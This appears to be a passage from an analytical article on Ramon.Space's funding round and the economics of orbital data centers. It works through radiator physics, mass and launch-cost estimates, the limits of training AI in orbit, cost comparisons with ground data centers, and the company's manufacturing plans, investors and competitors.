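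It also strengthens the downlink argument. A commercial operator can rent ground stations worldwide, but a defense ministry may refuse to send secret images through a foreign one. A satellite in a near-polar orbit comes within range of stations in a country such as Italy only a few times a day, so the 11 extra passes in the example might not be available at any price. Processing the images on board would let the country make better use of its own stations. As Thummala and Falco point out, rules on data sovereignty, export control or encryption keys can exclude a location even if it is best in every other way.

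AI sovereignty usually means that a country can train and run AI models without depending on foreign companies. It is a much weaker reason to compute in orbit, because a government can guard and repair a data center on its own soil but usually needs a foreign rocket to launch one. The two aims overlap mainly when a country wants to analyze its own satellite images with its own AI.

A government that wants sovereignty may still buy foreign equipment, which is good for an exporter like Ramon.Space. Planet, an American company, supplied Sweden's satellite, and SpaceX launched it. Italy's fire-mapping satellites use a computing platform from the Swedish company Unibap with an AI chip from Intel. A stricter government would develop its own equipment, as Israel did with Ramon Chips. If many countries did the same, the desire for sovereignty would create competitors for Ramon.Space as well as customers.

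## Power, heat and cost compared with data centers on Earth

Ramon.Space has not announced plans to offer general computing for users on Earth. Doing so would require satellites with thousands of times the power of an onboard computer. Their ability to compete with data centers on the ground would depend on how much they weigh, how they shed heat and how much they cost to launch.

### The case for computing in orbit

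Above the atmosphere, a surface facing the Sun receives about 1,361 watts of sunlight per square meter. A satellite in a "dawn-dusk" orbit follows the line between day and night, so it almost never enters the Earth's shadow. A solar panel there can collect up to eight times as much energy in a year as one at middle latitudes on the ground, according to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. Philip Johnston of Starcloud argues in McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space* that operators of orbital data centers also save the cost of batteries, backup power, chillers and cooling towers.

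Speed of deployment may matter more than cheap energy. Turyshev cites forecasts that data centers in the United States will use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2028, up from 176 in 2023. That would add 17 to 46 gigawatts to the average load, and grid operators have to deliver the power where companies want to build. Patrick Bowen, who runs the chip developer Neurophos, told TechTarget that the wait for new generators is approaching ten years, and said of SpaceX's plans, "It just needs to be faster." Jonny Dyer, chief executive of the satellite maker Muon Space, notes in Space Capital's *Orbital Data Centers: The Honest Case* (2026) that satellites also don't need permits from local councils.

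Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, sums up the argument in a calculation that van Berkel quotes. If SpaceX launched a million tons of satellites a year, and each ton provided 100 kilowatts of computing power, it would add 100 gigawatts of AI computing annually. Each kilowatt would then require only 10 kilograms of satellite. At $200 per kilogram, a price that SpaceX's new Starship rocket might eventually reach, launch would cost $2,000 per kilowatt.

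Van Berkel estimates that building a 1-gigawatt AI data center on the ground costs $35 billion to $60 billion, or $35,000 to $60,000 per kilowatt. Launch costs would be small by comparison.

In van Berkel's breakdown, the same data center spends about $0.6 billion a year on energy, or $3 billion over five years, while its electrical equipment, cooling, water supply, land and buildings cost roughly $26 billion to $41 billion. An orbital data center would therefore save money mainly by avoiding these infrastructure costs rather than by getting free electricity, but it would have to pay for solar panels, radiators and rockets instead.

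### How large a radiator has to be

The heat from a satellite's computers, which nearly equals the power they use, can leave only as infrared light. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the amount an ideal surface sheds:

P = AσT⁴

P is the power in watts, A is the radiating area in square meters, and T is the temperature in kelvins, which count from absolute zero. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a radiator that is 10% hotter sheds 46% more heat.

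Musk has said that AI chips operate at 370 kelvins (97 °C). At that temperature, each square meter of an ideal radiator sheds about 1,060 watts (370⁴ × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸). Van Berkel estimates that the solar panels of a Starlink V2 Mini satellite produce 40 kilowatts. Shedding all of that power as heat would take 38 square meters of radiating surface, or a 19-square-meter panel if both faces radiated freely. Pictures of the satellite suggest that its radiators are two to three times smaller, perhaps because the solar panels produce less than van Berkel assumed or because some of their power goes into batteries.

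A real radiator needs more area than the formula gives. Turyshev calculates about 2,500 square meters, a square 50 meters on a side, for a satellite that delivers 1 megawatt to its computers. The formula's ideal area at 370 kelvins is about 940 square meters. The table adds Turyshev's assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption added | Heat shed per square meter | Area needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal surface at 370 K, 1 megawatt of heat | 1,063 W | 941 m² |
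| Pumps, radios and other equipment add 25% more heat | 1,063 W | 1,176 m² |
| The radiator runs at 350 K | 851 W | 1,469 m² |
| The surface emits 90% of the ideal amount and has only a partial view of space | 651 W | 1,920 m² |
| It absorbs 150 watts per square meter from the Sun, the Earth and the rest of the satellite | 501 W | 2,496 m² |

Together, these small steps multiply the area by about 2.7. The lower temperature is needed because heat will only flow from the chips to the radiator if the radiator is cooler. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) lists 105 °C as the temperature Nvidia's chips must stay below. A radiator at 97 °C would leave a difference of only 8 degrees to move heat from the chip, through the coolant and into the panel.

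Other estimates call for even larger radiators. BCG, a consulting firm, expects a 100-kilowatt satellite to need about 400 square meters of radiator, compared with 250 at Turyshev's rate. It also mentions that SpaceX recently unveiled 110-square-meter radiators, a sign that cooling may be improving faster than expected, but it doesn't say how many kilowatts they would serve. *Space-CIM* uses a deliberately cautious 100 watts per square meter, which would require 1,000 square meters for the same satellite.

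If the radiator is too small, the chips have to slow down. *Space-CIM* simulated a 400-watt AI chip attached to a radiator that could shed only 200 watts. The chip had to cut its clock speed by more than half because its processing core overheated even when the total heat was within the radiator's limit.

This problem barely affects the computers Ramon.Space has made so far. Its RC64 processor uses 5 watts, so at Turyshev's final rate of 501 watts per square meter, it needs a radiator of about 10 cm by 10 cm. According to Nexithon Technologies, Shabtai has acknowledged that nobody can simply attach a data center from the ground to a satellite.

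### Mass per kilowatt

Turyshev adds up the weight of the 1-megawatt satellite in the same way. The computers and other equipment need 1.25 megawatts. The solar panels must supply about 1.7 megawatts when new, to cover electrical losses, short interruptions in sunlight, and the roughly 15% of output they lose as they age. At 300 watts per square meter, that takes 5,640 square meters of panels.

| Part of the satellite | Area | Mass per kilowatt |
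|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 5,640 m² | 16.9 kg |
| Batteries, in a dawn-dusk orbit | – | 0 |
| Radiators | 2,500 m² | 12.5 kg |
| Structure, propulsion, communications, shielding and computer packaging | – | 5–30 kg |
| Total | | 34–59 kg |

The figure of zero for batteries depends on the orbit. In an ordinary orbit at 550 km, a satellite passes through the Earth's shadow on each circuit and needs batteries. Turyshev's formulas give 4 to 8 kg of batteries per kilowatt if the satellite drains them by 80% each time, which it would do more than 27,000 times over five years. If it drained them by only 30% to make them last longer, it would need 12 to 21 kg per kilowatt. Recharging the batteries would also require almost 10 kg of additional solar panels.

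The last group of parts varies most because it depends on the design. Turyshev's example cluster has 20 satellites with 100 kilowatts each and four more for communication with the ground. It comes to about 49 kg per kilowatt, or 98 tons for 2 megawatts.

Existing satellites don't show whether Musk's 10 kg per kilowatt is realistic. Van Berkel lists Starlink's new V3 satellite at 2,000 kg and estimates that its solar panels produce 100 kilowatts, or 20 kg per kilowatt. Gaalema and colleagues assume less efficient solar cells and estimate about 60 kilowatts, or 33 kg per kilowatt. Even at 20 kg per kilowatt, SpaceX would have to halve the weight for the same power. The comparison is inexact because the V3 is a communications satellite, which lacks the computers of a data center but carries large antennas that a data center might not need.

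### What a kilogram may cost

By Turyshev's calculation, a data center in orbit can compete on cost only if launching and building it costs no more per kilowatt than the building, power supply and cooling of one on the ground. The orbital figure is the launch price per kilogram plus the construction cost per kilogram, multiplied by the mass per kilowatt. The comparison excludes chips because both kinds of data center need them. Turyshev puts the ground cost at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, so for a satellite at 40 kg per kilowatt, launch and construction together can cost at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram.

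SpaceX's published price for a Falcon 9 is $74 million for up to 22,000 kg, or about $3,360 per kilogram with a full load. Launch alone would cost 3.4 to 13.5 times the allowance. Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on operations and ground links reduces the allowance by a further $25 per kilogram.

Two of these numbers, the mass and the launch price, are different in Musk's argument. The table compares their effects on the combined cost of building and launching a satellite, assuming that building it costs a hypothetical $1,000 per kilogram.

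| Launch price | 40 kg per kilowatt | 10 kg per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| $3,360 per kg | $174,000 per kW | $44,000 per kW |
| $200 per kg | $48,000 per kW | $12,000 per kW |

Cutting the launch price from $3,360 to $200 per kilogram reduces the launch bill by a factor of 17, while cutting the mass from 40 kg to 10 kg reduces it by a factor of four. But lower mass also reduces the cost of building the satellite, which a lower launch price does not, so in the table it saves slightly more overall. The two savings are equal when construction costs about $850 per kilogram, and above that lower mass saves more.

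Only both changes together fit within the ground cost of $10,000 to $40,000. Lowering the mass without changing the construction cost may also be optimistic, since very light solar panels and radiators would probably cost more per kilogram.

### A panel that does three jobs

Gaalema and colleagues at the University of Austin have published a design that would, in theory, meet Musk's target. Most proposals put the solar panels, computers and radiators in separate structures, but this design combines them in panels 1.7 meters on a side. Solar cells cover the front of each panel, a small computer sits behind them, and the back serves as the radiator. Each panel delivers about 1 kilowatt to its computer.

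The radiator is a vapor chamber, a flat, sealed container with a little water inside. The water evaporates near the chips, condenses across the cooler parts of the panel and flows back through a mesh without pumps. The radiator runs at only about 35 °C, so it has to be much larger than a hotter one. The larger size adds weight, but the radiator also holds up the solar cells and replaces their usual frame.

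The complete panel weighs 3.1 kg per square meter. The roll-out solar arrays on the International Space Station weigh about twice that, even though they carry no computers or radiators. About 16,000 panels would form a strip about 20 meters wide and 2.2 km long. The whole satellite would weigh 150 tons, fit inside one Starship and provide 16 megawatts, or 112 kilowatts per ton.

The design shows that no physical law rules out Musk's figure, but it is far from an engineering result. It would require someone to develop custom versions of every component, including solar cells that produce about five times as much power per kilogram as existing arrays. Its mass budget also has no separate allowance for aging cells, and adding Turyshev's 15% would raise the mass to about 10.5 kg per kilowatt.

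The panels are also thinner than the 10 mm aluminum shield in Google's radiation estimate. Giving only the computers that much shielding would add less than 1 kg per kilowatt but would make the panels harder to roll up. Gaalema and colleagues give no total cost because they consider the prices of solar cells, radiators and chips too uncertain.

### Launch prices and Starship

Analysts use very different figures for the current cost of a launch. Turyshev uses SpaceX's public price of $3,360 per kilogram, BCG about $1,500, and Bain & Company about $600, which it calls the current cost of a Falcon 9 launch. Some of the difference may be SpaceX's profit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite estimates of its margin as high as 75%, which would put its own cost at about $840 per kilogram. SpaceX could then launch its own data centers for much less than it charges competitors, so $600 might be reasonable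 for SpaceX but not for its customers.

Any much larger fall in launch costs depends on Starship, a rocket that SpaceX intends to reuse completely. Starship first reached orbit in September 2026 and released satellites there, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Reaches Orbit, Deploys Next-Gen Starlinks*. The attempt came 18 years after the company's first rocket reached orbit, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX to launch first Starlink V3 satellites to orbit on Starship* (2026).

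On the next flight, a 22-hour test in November, SpaceX abandoned its attempt to catch the booster at the launch tower, according to Space.com's *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*. The rocket released 26 Starlink satellites, but the booster came down in the Gulf of Mexico. EconoTimes' *Starship Reaches Orbit as Super Heavy Splashes Down in the Gulf* (2026) adds that SpaceX had planned to recover both stages and did not yet know what had gone wrong with the booster. Starship can therefore deliver satellites, but these flights do not show that it can be reused fully and often, as the low prices require.

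Google's forecast extends a trend in SpaceX's launch prices. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that the price per kilogram has fallen by about 20% each time the total mass SpaceX has launched doubled. If that continued and Starship flew about 180 times a year, the price would fall below $200 per kilogram by around 2035. With 70% fewer flights, it would fall to about $300. They also used Starship's specifications to estimate a cost of $60 per kilogram if SpaceX used each component ten times, or $15 if it used each one 100 times.

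Google's researchers then compared launch costs with electricity bills. At $200 per kilogram, launching a satellite like Starlink's second version would cost about $810 per kilowatt per year of service, and launching heavier types would cost up to $7,500. Data centers in the United States pay $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year for electricity. TechTarget reports that Google's figure is about $14,700 at today's launch prices.

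The paper's calculation covers only the launch, not building the satellite, although TechTarget calls the result the cost of orbital power. The researchers say it isn't a full economic analysis.

Starcloud's Johnston says data centers in orbit become competitive when launch prices fall to about $500 per kilogram. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, from the research institute Forethought, puts the threshold at roughly $250, and Bain puts it at $50 to $100. Forethought compares solar power in space with power from a ground site that has no grid connection, while Bain compares complete data centers. Johnston's company would benefit if investors believed his higher figure.

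Launch capacity also limits the speed advantage of orbital data centers. Bain calculates that 1 gigawatt of orbital computing would take about 1,000 Falcon 9 launches, and Dyer puts the rocket's current rate at 100 to 200 a year. Google's 180 Starship flights a year could carry 1.2 to 1.6 gigawatts at Bain's implied 23 kg per kilowatt, if each flight lifted the 150 to 200 tons SpaceX is aiming for. Turyshev cites forecasts that the average load of American data centers will grow by 3.4 to 9.2 gigawatts a year. An operator might get one satellite running sooner than a building on the ground, but the industry as a whole would have to wait for rockets instead of grid connections.

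Van Berkel also points to environmental damage that wouldn't be included in the operator's costs. Satellites in low Earth orbit last about five years and then burn up, leaving aluminum oxide particles in the atmosphere. A simulation by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration found that 10,000 tons of satellites re-entering each year would change temperatures in the upper atmosphere by up to 1.5 degrees and affect the ozone layer. Even at Musk's 10 kg per kilowatt, replacing 5 gigawatts of satellites every five years would result in an average of 10,000 tons re-entering each year.

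### Data sent and energy used

A satellite with enough power and a large enough radiator still has to exchange data with the ground. Turyshev measures this need with a ratio called communication intensity, which divides the data a job sends up and down by the energy its computers use. A job with a low ratio does a lot of computing for the amount of data it transfers. A satellite's links and power set the maximum ratio it can support.

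In one example, a 1-megawatt satellite has a laser link that can carry 200 gigabits per second. The satellite is in range of a ground station 20% of the time, and at least one of the four stations has a clear sky 94% of the time. Pointing, interruptions and error correction reduce the remaining capacity by 30%, so the link averages about 26 gigabits per second. If the computers are busy 80% of the time, the satellite can exchange about 15 gigabytes with the ground for each kilowatt-hour they use.

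Text answers fall far below this limit. Suppose a question and its answer together take up 4 kilobytes, and the answer is 500 tokens (words or parts of words) long. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that a coming generation of chips could produce a token with about 0.2 joules. One kilowatt-hour would then produce 36,000 answers. With their questions, these would total 0.14 gigabytes, about a hundredth of the limit. If the chips used more energy per answer, the amount of data per kilowatt-hour would be even lower.

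Screening images, by contrast, takes very little energy for the amount of data involved. The ship detector that Goudemant and colleagues tested would use about 36 watt-hours to search a terabyte of images. Sending those images up from Earth would mean uploading about 28,000 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour of computing, nearly 1,900 times the limit. The limit is no obstacle to the in-orbit processing Ramon.Space has in mind, because those images are taken in space.

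A larger satellite with ten times the power and the same link could exchange only 1.5 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour, so the operator would have to add links as well. The operator could instead buy capacity on a relay network. Turyshev calculates that this is cheaper than building ground stations if the relay costs less than about 1 cent per gigabyte, assuming the stations would cost $10,000 per kilowatt and the job uses all 15 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour. A chatbot would probably need a relay anyway, because users want immediate answers and the ratio measures only average traffic.

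### Why answering questions is easier than training

Training a large AI model can pass Turyshev's test because it sends little data to the ground if the operator loads the training text in advance. The difficulty is the traffic between satellites. In July 2026, Van Berkel compared 8,000 racks in a data center on the ground with 8,000 satellites, each with about as much computing power as one rack.

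In the training method van Berkel considers, every rack or satellite holds a copy of the model and trains it on its own part of the data. After each step, the machines must average the changes each has computed, so that all the copies stay the same. No machine can start the next step until the averages have arrived.

A ground data center connects its racks through layers of switches, with enough cables for half the racks to exchange data with the other half at high speed. Satellites would use lasers to pass data from neighbor to neighbor. Van Berkel considers two arrangements, a flat grid with four links per satellite and a cube with six. Each laser carries 100 gigabits per second, like Starlink's.

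| | Ground | Flat grid | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exchanged between two halves of the network, per second | 28,800 terabytes | 2.25 terabytes | 10 terabytes |
| Delay across the network | 4 microseconds | 1,800 microseconds | 600 microseconds |
| Training speed, in billion billion operations per second | 2,000 | about 1 | about 5 |

The last row follows from van Berkel's estimate that training a model with a trillion parameters takes about 500,000 operations for every byte that crosses the middle of the network. On the ground, the speed of the chips limits training, but in orbit the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting for data, and the cube would train about 400 times more slowly. Van Berkel concludes that orbital training would cost at least 100 times as much, and calls this a rough indication.

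The ratio depends heavily on the speed of the laser links. Google wants links of 10 terabits per second between satellites flying close together, 100 times the rate van Berkel assumes. With those links, the cube would reach about a quarter of the speed on the ground, by the same calculation. Google has achieved 800 gigabits per second in each direction in a laboratory test over a short distance.

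Even with Google's links, delays would still be longer than on the ground, and common averaging methods send data across the network several times. The operator would also have to aim up to 48,000 laser beams between satellites a few hundred meters apart. Van Berkel calls competitive training in orbit within two or three years "not credible" and considers even ten years optimistic.

This weakens NSDPI's case for AI training as an early use of orbital data centers. Even if users can wait for the result, the computers would sit idle most of the time if they had to wait for one another.

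Answering questions with a trained model avoids the problem. The model can run on a few racks, and van Berkel expects that more efficient chips will soon allow it to fit on a single satellite. Each satellite could then answer questions on its own, without fast links to its neighbors. Speed would depend mainly on the memory beside the chips, as it does on the ground.

The integrated-panel design follows the same approach. Gaalema and colleagues calculate that 512 panels, connected by copper wires, could serve 256 users at once at 553 tokens per second each. That would take about half a megawatt of power, so a large model might need more than one of van Berkel's 100-kilowatt satellites, or a bigger satellite. Inference in orbit is technically plausible, but it would still have to compete on price.

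### How much more would it cost?

Nexithon Technologies, writing about Ramon.Space's funding round, said orbital data centers cost eight to ten times as much as those on the ground. In its comparison table, it attributes this figure to Muon Space, Bain and BCG, but only Dyer of Muon Space gave it. Bain and BCG published much lower ratios.

IBM cites a calculator by Andrew McCalip, an engineer at the space company Varda, that puts a 1-gigawatt center at $51 billion in orbit and $16 billion on the ground, including five years of operation. Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026) gives $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on the ground, excluding the computers. Turyshev's launch figures also allow a rough comparison.

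| Estimate | Orbital cost today, relative to the ground | Does it include the chips? | Launch price used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyer (Muon Space) | 8–10 times | Not stated | "Today's", no figure |
| Turyshev, launch alone at 40 kg per kilowatt | 3.4–13.5 times | No | $3,360 per kg |
| Futurum Group | 4.4 times | No | Not stated |
| McCalip's calculator | 3.2 times | Probably not | Current prices |
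| BCG | 2.5–3 times | Yes | $1,500 per kg |
| Bain | 1.5 times | Apparently | $600 per kg |

Much of the disagreement comes from whether the estimates include chips. Chips cost about the same in space and on Earth, so including them lowers the ratio between the two totals. Van Berkel estimates that computing hardware costs $12 to $20 per watt. Adding that to both of Futurum's figures lowers its ratio from 4.4 to between 2.6 and 3, almost exactly BCG's range.

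Launch prices explain much of the rest. Bain's 23 kg per kilowatt would cost about $14,000 to launch at $600 per kilogram, but $77,000 at SpaceX's public price. With van Berkel's figures for the cost of a ground data center, that change alone would raise Bain's ratio from 1.5 to roughly 3. Bain's conclusion that orbit could become cheaper by the mid-2030s therefore applies more to SpaceX than to an operator that has to buy launches.

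Dyer's ratio is the least documented, because Space Capital's account of the talk contains no calculation. Turyshev's range suggests it could be right for infrastructure without chips. Dyer said that closing the gap would take a fivefold fall in launch costs and about ten times as many flights. But a fivefold fall couldn't close an eightfold gap even if launch were the entire cost, so the satellites would also have to become cheaper or lighter. Dyer still expects data centers to move into orbit eventually, and Muon Space builds satellites with onboard AI.

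In the most detailed estimate, BCG puts the cost of 1 megawatt of orbital computing at $660 million to $750 million over 20 years, compared with $230 million to $300 million on the ground. Launch makes up about a fifth of the orbital cost, so orbit would still be about twice as expensive if launches were free. Chips make up about half, so the orbital operator spends more on chips alone than the ground operator spends on everything. A likely reason is that a fault a technician could fix on the ground can force the operator to retire a whole satellite, including its working chips.

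BCG's forecasts therefore depend on satellite failure rates as well as launch prices. In its realistic case, launch prices fall by 67% and satellites become half as heavy over the next five to ten years. A data center in orbit then costs 1.8 times as much as one on the ground if 30% of satellites fail, and 1.5 times as much if 10% fail. With full use of Starship and larger satellites, the ratio falls to 1.2 at a 10% failure rate and 1.1 at 5%. BCG doesn't specify the period over which it counts failures, and no operator has run enough of these satellites to know the true rate.

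BCG still expects orbit to win 10 to 15% of the AI data center market by 2040. In its forecast, most of orbit's potential market is inference that doesn't need an immediate answer, such as translating documents in bulk. This part of the forecast is unconvincing, because jobs that can tolerate a delay could also run on the ground, where BCG expects them to cost less. Orbit would need another advantage, such as avoiding a long wait for power on Earth. Forethought considers it very unlikely that more than 10% of new data center capacity will go into space in the next few years.

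These ratios don't apply to the onboard computers that Ramon.Space sells today, and they don't apply directly to data centers for information collected in space. A 30-watt computer needs less than 2 kg of solar panels, radiators and supporting equipment at Turyshev's highest figure for mass per kilowatt. Launching that mass on a Falcon 9 would cost about $6,000 at the public price. Even if a small system weighed ten times as much per watt, the launch would cost about $60,000, which an operator could recover by buying about 300 fewer ground-station passes at $200 each.

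## What the investors are paying for

Ramon.Space plans to use the $124 million mainly to make many more onboard computers. It is also working on an orbital data center, but has published far less about it.

### From thousands of units to tens of thousands

Ramon.Space wants to increase its output from thousands of computing units a year to tens of thousands or more, according to a blog post by Nexithon Technologies, the only public source for these figures. The Jerusalem Post reports a claim that manufacturers could produce the company's systems "by the millions".

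Even an output of thousands of units a year is hard to reconcile with the company's other published information. According to its home page, it has hundreds of units in space after more than a decade of flights. Its largest known order, from the satellite operator Eutelsat, is for 70 sets of equipment. If the reported price of $70 million covers only those sets, each costs about $1 million. At that price, 2,000 complete computers a year would bring in $2 billion, which is implausible for a company with 130 employees. The "units" are probably circuit boards or small modules, several of which go into one computer. The output figure might also describe the production line's capacity rather than sales.

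The larger target would require many satellites even if Ramon.Space counts boards. *Muon Space raises $250M at $1.5B valuation to scale up satellite output* (Riley, 2026) describes a new factory where Muon wants to be able to build up to 500 satellites a year by 2027. If each satellite carried 20 Ramon.Space boards, they would use 10,000 boards a year. Ramon.Space would need several customers of that size to reach the target.

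Ramon.Space doesn't have to build its own factory, because the Foxconn subsidiary Ingrasys manufactures its computers under the 2023 agreement. Ramon.Space announced at the time that Ingrasys had been certified to AS9100, a quality standard for aerospace suppliers, and was preparing the production line. The money for "production capacity" will therefore probably go mostly to components, test equipment and staff. A satellite computer maker has to buy many parts long before the customer pays for the finished product.

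By March 2026, Ramon.Space was calling Ingrasys a key manufacturing partner, so production seems to have begun. Neither company has published how many computers the line has made. The certification covers the factory's quality control, not its production capacity.

The Eutelsat order will be the first public test of this arrangement. According to Ramon.Space, the 70 sets are digital channelizers for Eutelsat's OneWeb satellites. A channelizer divides a band of radio signals into channels and directs each one to the right antenna. The new ones replace analog equipment, and Eutelsat can reprogram them in orbit. The contract includes an option for more, and the companies expected launches to start at the end of 2026.

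| Part of the plan | Evidence so far | Still only a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Computers for satellites | Eutelsat's order for 70 sets | Regular service on OneWeb satellites |
| Large-scale production | An agreement with Ingrasys, which has aerospace certification | Tens of thousands of units a year |
| Orbital data center | Published designs and a development partnership | Early samples in 2026, launches in 2027 and 2028 |

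### The data center prototype

Ramon.Space and Ingrasys plan to begin with a prototype. According to Payload, they aim to have infrastructure that can grow with demand by the end of the decade. Their announcement doesn't give the prototype's power, storage capacity, orbit or first customer. It also ties later deployments to the industry's overall growth, so the partners haven't committed to building a data center of any particular size.

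"Early samples" could mean a complete small satellite or a few circuit boards on someone else's satellite. In November 2026, Ramon.Space still listed orbital data centers among future uses of its computers, and The Jerusalem Post's report on the funding doesn't mention a sample in orbit.

The prototype would demonstrate something new only if it accepted data or programs from another satellite and returned a useful result. Having a paying customer supply the computing work would help.

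Ingrasys makes servers for data centers on Earth, so it is a well-qualified partner for mass production. But as both the manufacturer and a main backer of the 2023 funding round, it benefits if other people believe in the project, so its involvement isn't independent evidence that orbital data centers will succeed.

### Why Micron might want a stake

Micron already sold memory for use in space when it invested in Ramon.Space. In July 2025, Micron (2025) introduced a radiation-tolerant flash chip that holds 256 gigabits, or 32 gigabytes. The chip was the first in a planned range that would also include working memory and the small, reliable chips that computers use to start up. Micron said demand was growing for computers that process data in orbit.

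Before that, Micron's space customers had to buy ordinary chips and test them for radiation themselves. In Chip Briefing's *An Interview with David Henderson, Director of Industrial Segment, Micron Technology*, Henderson said customers had spent the previous three or four years asking Micron to do more. Testing is slow, partly because companies have to queue for a radiation beam. Micron now puts the chips through a year-long screening process and supplies the test results with them.

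Ramon.Space could be a good customer for Micron. Its NuStream storage system holds one terabyte, which would take at least 32 of Micron's chips, not counting the spare capacity needed as the memory wears out. A thousand systems would need at least 32,000 chips. That's a small order for a company that supplies phones and data centers, but it could matter to a new product line.

Nexithon Technologies attributes the investment to Micron's work on a space-qualified chip. This is plausible, although the first chip had already been on sale for 16 months, so Micron would be looking for buyers and advice on what to make next. Micron's product page *Mission-critical memory, engineered for extremes* advertises cooperation with processor suppliers, and Ramon.Space designs processors.

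The two companies' approaches partly compete, because Ramon.Space's software corrects radiation errors in ordinary flash and so reduces the need for specially tested chips. But Micron sells ordinary flash too, and Henderson said it also plans a denser space product that stores three bits in each memory cell instead of one. Each cell would hold one of eight levels of charge rather than one of two, so a smaller disturbance could cause an error. Ramon.Space's error correction could make these chips more useful in orbit. Neither company has announced such a joint product.

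Micron also invests to learn what kinds of memory customers will need. When Micron (2026) launched a $250 million fund for AI startups in August, it said the fund would provide earlier insight into future technologies. The announcement doesn't mention space or Ramon.Space, so it is evidence of Micron's general approach rather than its reasons for this deal.

All of these motives could justify a modest investment even if Micron considered large orbital data centers unlikely. The company could sell memory for onboard computers now and be well placed to supply a bigger market if one developed.

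### Rivals and possible customers

Ramon.Space sells equipment rather than computing time, so the companies that want to run data centers in orbit are mostly potential customers. Its direct rivals are other suppliers, such as Nvidia, which sells AI computers for satellites, and Unibap, whose computers process images on Italy's fire-mapping satellites.

Starcloud has flown the most powerful computer of any orbital data center startup. Its first satellite, launched in November 2025, carries an Nvidia H100, and the company says it has run a version of Google's Gemini AI model in orbit. Dina reports that Starcloud has raised $450 million in total and wants to launch 88,000 satellites with a combined 20 gigawatts of computing power, or about 227 kilowatts each. Its next two satellites, due in 2027, will have 8 kilowatts each. Starcloud also has to secure launches, and part of its new money is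 for that.

Starcloud could buy storage or a supervising computer from Ramon.Space, but Nvidia has an advantage because it supplies Starcloud's main chip, invested in Starcloud in August and is working with its engineers. Ramon.Space would have to offer something that Nvidia's system for orbit lacks, such as a proven ability to keep running after radiation faults.

Axiom Space has already chosen suppliers for its next machine, a data center node that it plans to install on the International Space Station in 2027 with its partner Spacebilt (Axiom Space, 2025). Phison will provide more than a petabyte of storage, about 1,000 times the capacity of NuStream. Microchip Technology will provide the PIC64-HPSC, a processor developed with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, to manage the servers and direct data from the laser links.

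That is very close to the job Ramon.Space intends for the RC64 in its data center design. Microchip is therefore a more direct rival than Axiom, and NASA's support gives Microchip's processor credibility with the government customers Ramon.Space wants. Phison's drives also show how much storage an operator can plan to fly using commercial products.

Muon Space could be a customer or a competitor. It sells complete missions, including the satellite, its software, the launch and operations in orbit. Riley reports that Muon has launched 11 satellites without a mission failure and has more than 50 in development. Its $250 million round will pay mainly for faster production, with some going to AI computing in orbit. Ramon.Space could supply that computing equipment, unless Muon develops its own and takes those satellites out of Ramon.Space's market.

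Two other startups are at an earlier stage. *Orbital raises $5M to build AI data centres in orbit* (Popa, 2026) reports that Orbital plans to test an AI chip aboard another company's spacecraft in 2027. The law firm Fenwick announced that its client Cowboy Space had raised $275 million at a valuation of $2 billion. Cowboy Space plans to build rockets whose upper stages would stay in orbit and serve as data centers.

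| Company | What it sells or plans to sell | Money raised | Hardware in space | Relationship to Ramon.Space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramon.Space | Computers for satellites | About $180 million in total | Chips on about 50 missions, mostly an older model | – |
| Starcloud | AI computing in orbit | $450 million in total | One satellite with an Nvidia H100 | Possible customer, with close ties to Nvidia |
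| Axiom Space | Storage and computing for spacecraft | No separate figure for data centers | One test unit and two small nodes | Possible customer, but has chosen other suppliers for its next node |
| Muon Space | Complete satellite missions | More than $386 million in total | 11 satellites | Possible customer or competitor |
| Cowboy Space | Data centers in rocket stages | $275 million in its latest round | Still has to build its rocket | Possible customer |
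| Orbital | AI computing in orbit | $5 million in its first round | First test planned for 2027 | Possible customer |
| Google's Project Suncatcher | Research into AI computing in orbit | No published budget | Two test satellites planned by early 2027 | Unlikely customer for AI chips, since it uses its own |

The largest plans come from rocket companies. SpaceX has asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to operate up to a million data center satellites, and Blue Origin has asked for 51,600. An application secures a place in the licensing process but doesn't oblige a company to build all the satellites, so these numbers are much weaker evidence of what will be built than a launch contract or a finished factory.

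SpaceX both helps Ramon.Space and limits its market. Shabtai told Globes that SpaceX was "one of the key catalysts for this market", because cheaper launches have brought more companies into space. But SpaceX designs its own satellites and is working with Nvidia on computers for them. If SpaceX built most of the world's orbital data centers, Ramon.Space might get few orders even if the industry grew substantially.

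### Does the investment show that server farms are coming?

A reader of the headlines might conclude that server farms in space are on their way because experienced investors have put $124 million into one of their suppliers. The argument depends on three assumptions:

1. Ramon.Space raised the money for server farms in space.
2. The investors can earn a good return only if these server farms succeed.
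3. Investors like PSG and Micron are good judges of whether they will succeed.

Ramon.Space's spending plans put production of onboard computers first, which contradicts the idea that the money is mainly for server farms. In a blog post shortly after SpaceX went public, the company cited shortages of power and land on Earth as reasons for interest in space. It also acknowledged that "Not every workload belongs in orbit" and argued mainly for processing data that satellites create.

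The same processors, storage and production line would serve an orbital data center, so money spent on onboard computers also prepares the company to supply one. But that preparation isn't evidence of demand for orbital data centers. The planned data center would also serve satellites, so its success wouldn't show that chatbots or AI training should move into orbit.

The investors' return doesn't have to come from data centers either. Suppose the round valued Ramon.Space at $500 million and PSG wants to triple its money. The company would have to be worth $1.5 billion, ignoring any shares it issues later. If a buyer would pay five times annual sales, Ramon.Space would need sales of $300 million a year. At $1 million per satellite, that means equipping 300 satellites a year, or more than four orders the size of Eutelsat's. If the round valued the company at $1 billion, it would need to equip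 twice as many satellites.

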